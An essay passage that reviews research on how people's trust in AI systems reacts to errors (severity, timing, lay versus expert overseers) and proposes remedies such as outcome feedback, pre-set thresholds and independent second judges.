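How much harm an error does is separate from what it shows about calibration. *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a University at Buffalo news release about research on employees, reports that people tend to forgive small AI errors, but that a major one sharply reduces trust whatever the system's reputation. A harmful failure can justify tighter checks because the next one would be harmful too. But if the system had given the event an 80% chance, the failure is no stronger evidence of miscalibration than a minor one at the same probability.

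### Early and late errors

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether early or late errors do more damage. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 participants judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice. Their trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Their willingness to follow the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

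In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, with either no false alarms or one at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. They warn that designers could raise trust by making a sequence end well, which implies that late errors affect trust more. They also cite two conflicting studies of robots. In one, a failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than an earlier failure, while in the other, severe errors at the beginning did more damage to trust.

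Much of the disagreement may come from when trust was measured. Freel and colleagues asked about trust once, after the last image. By then, people who saw an error on the first image had seen 13 correct answers since, while those who saw it on the last image had seen none. If trust falls after any error and then recovers, a single rating at the end will make late errors look more damaging. Measurements taken just after each error can show the opposite, because people have seen few correct answers before an early error. A first error in the second case leaves a record of one right out of two, while a first error in the twelfth leaves 11 out of 12.

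Both reactions are understandable while the record is growing. By the end, however, one error in 14 is the same record wherever the error falls, and overseers can learn almost nothing from its position if the system hasn't changed. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied mainly on the expectations they held before seeing any record, unless they received feedback, in which case they gradually came to rely mainly on recent results.

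### Lay users and professional overseers

These findings come mostly from lay users. Massey and Wu tested mainly students, as did Jones and colleagues. Dietvorst and colleagues tested students and online workers, and Freel's participants only played the role of military operators or content moderators. A professional overseer may have hundreds of scored forecasts to review, statistical tools and weeks to decide, so the effects may not be the same size for professionals.

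There is little reason to assume that expertise removes the bias. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people with more knowledge of the subject relied less on an algorithm and performed worse. In the researchers' own experiments, participants were also less willing to bet on the model when the alternative was their own forecasts instead of a stranger's, although the two comparisons come from separate studies. A doctor or analyst whose judgement competes with the system's may therefore judge its errors too harshly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, but the survey can't show whether the algorithms were the reason.

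### Remedies

People need to see outcomes to judge a system. With feedback, participants in experiments by Jones and colleagues adopted the answers of helpful models 67% of the time and those of unhelpful models 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants adopted the unhelpful models' answers no less often. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that feedback generally increased trust and performance over time. But in an exploratory analysis, after the AI misled a participant, that participant's trust fell and their error rose on the next task.

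Showing outcomes one at a time is not enough, because most of Dietvorst's participants rejected a model they had just seen perform better. A summary with an interval, such as "72 of the last 100 came true, 95% interval 63–80%", might help by making a run of misses look less conclusive, though neither Dietvorst's team nor Massey and Wu tested one. Massey and Wu's results suggest that the summary should state a conclusion as well as the numbers behind it, because their participants neglected numbers that were always visible. Practice helped only in the first few of 18 rounds. An overseer could instead see the calculated probability that the system has changed, along with the assumptions behind it.

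Setting windows and thresholds before looking at the record would directly address the shift from 11% to 90% in the evidence people required. Massey and Wu did not test written rules, but they calculated that a perfect one would have predicted 69% of the balls correctly, compared with participants' 64%. An overseer would gain less from a rule that assumed the wrong rate of change. The rule should also include an exception for new kinds of failure and define them beforehand, or people will use the exception whenever an error upsets them.

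Dietvorst found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Letting them do so may stop them from abandoning a good system, but it doesn't help them notice a bad one, and their adjustments can introduce new errors.

A second person could also judge the record without knowing the details of the latest failure. If 38 of the last 200 forecasts at 80% failed, and the latest failure stopped a production line, this person would see only that 38 failed when 40 were expected to. The latest failure stays in the count, but someone else should investigate it, because a count can't reveal a new kind of fault.

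The support for using a second judge is indirect. In Dietvorst's studies, people who had not seen the model's errors made the better choice more often, but they had not seen its successes either and might have trusted a bad model just as readily. The second judge therefore needs the full record, and should write down a conclusion before discussing it with the first judge.
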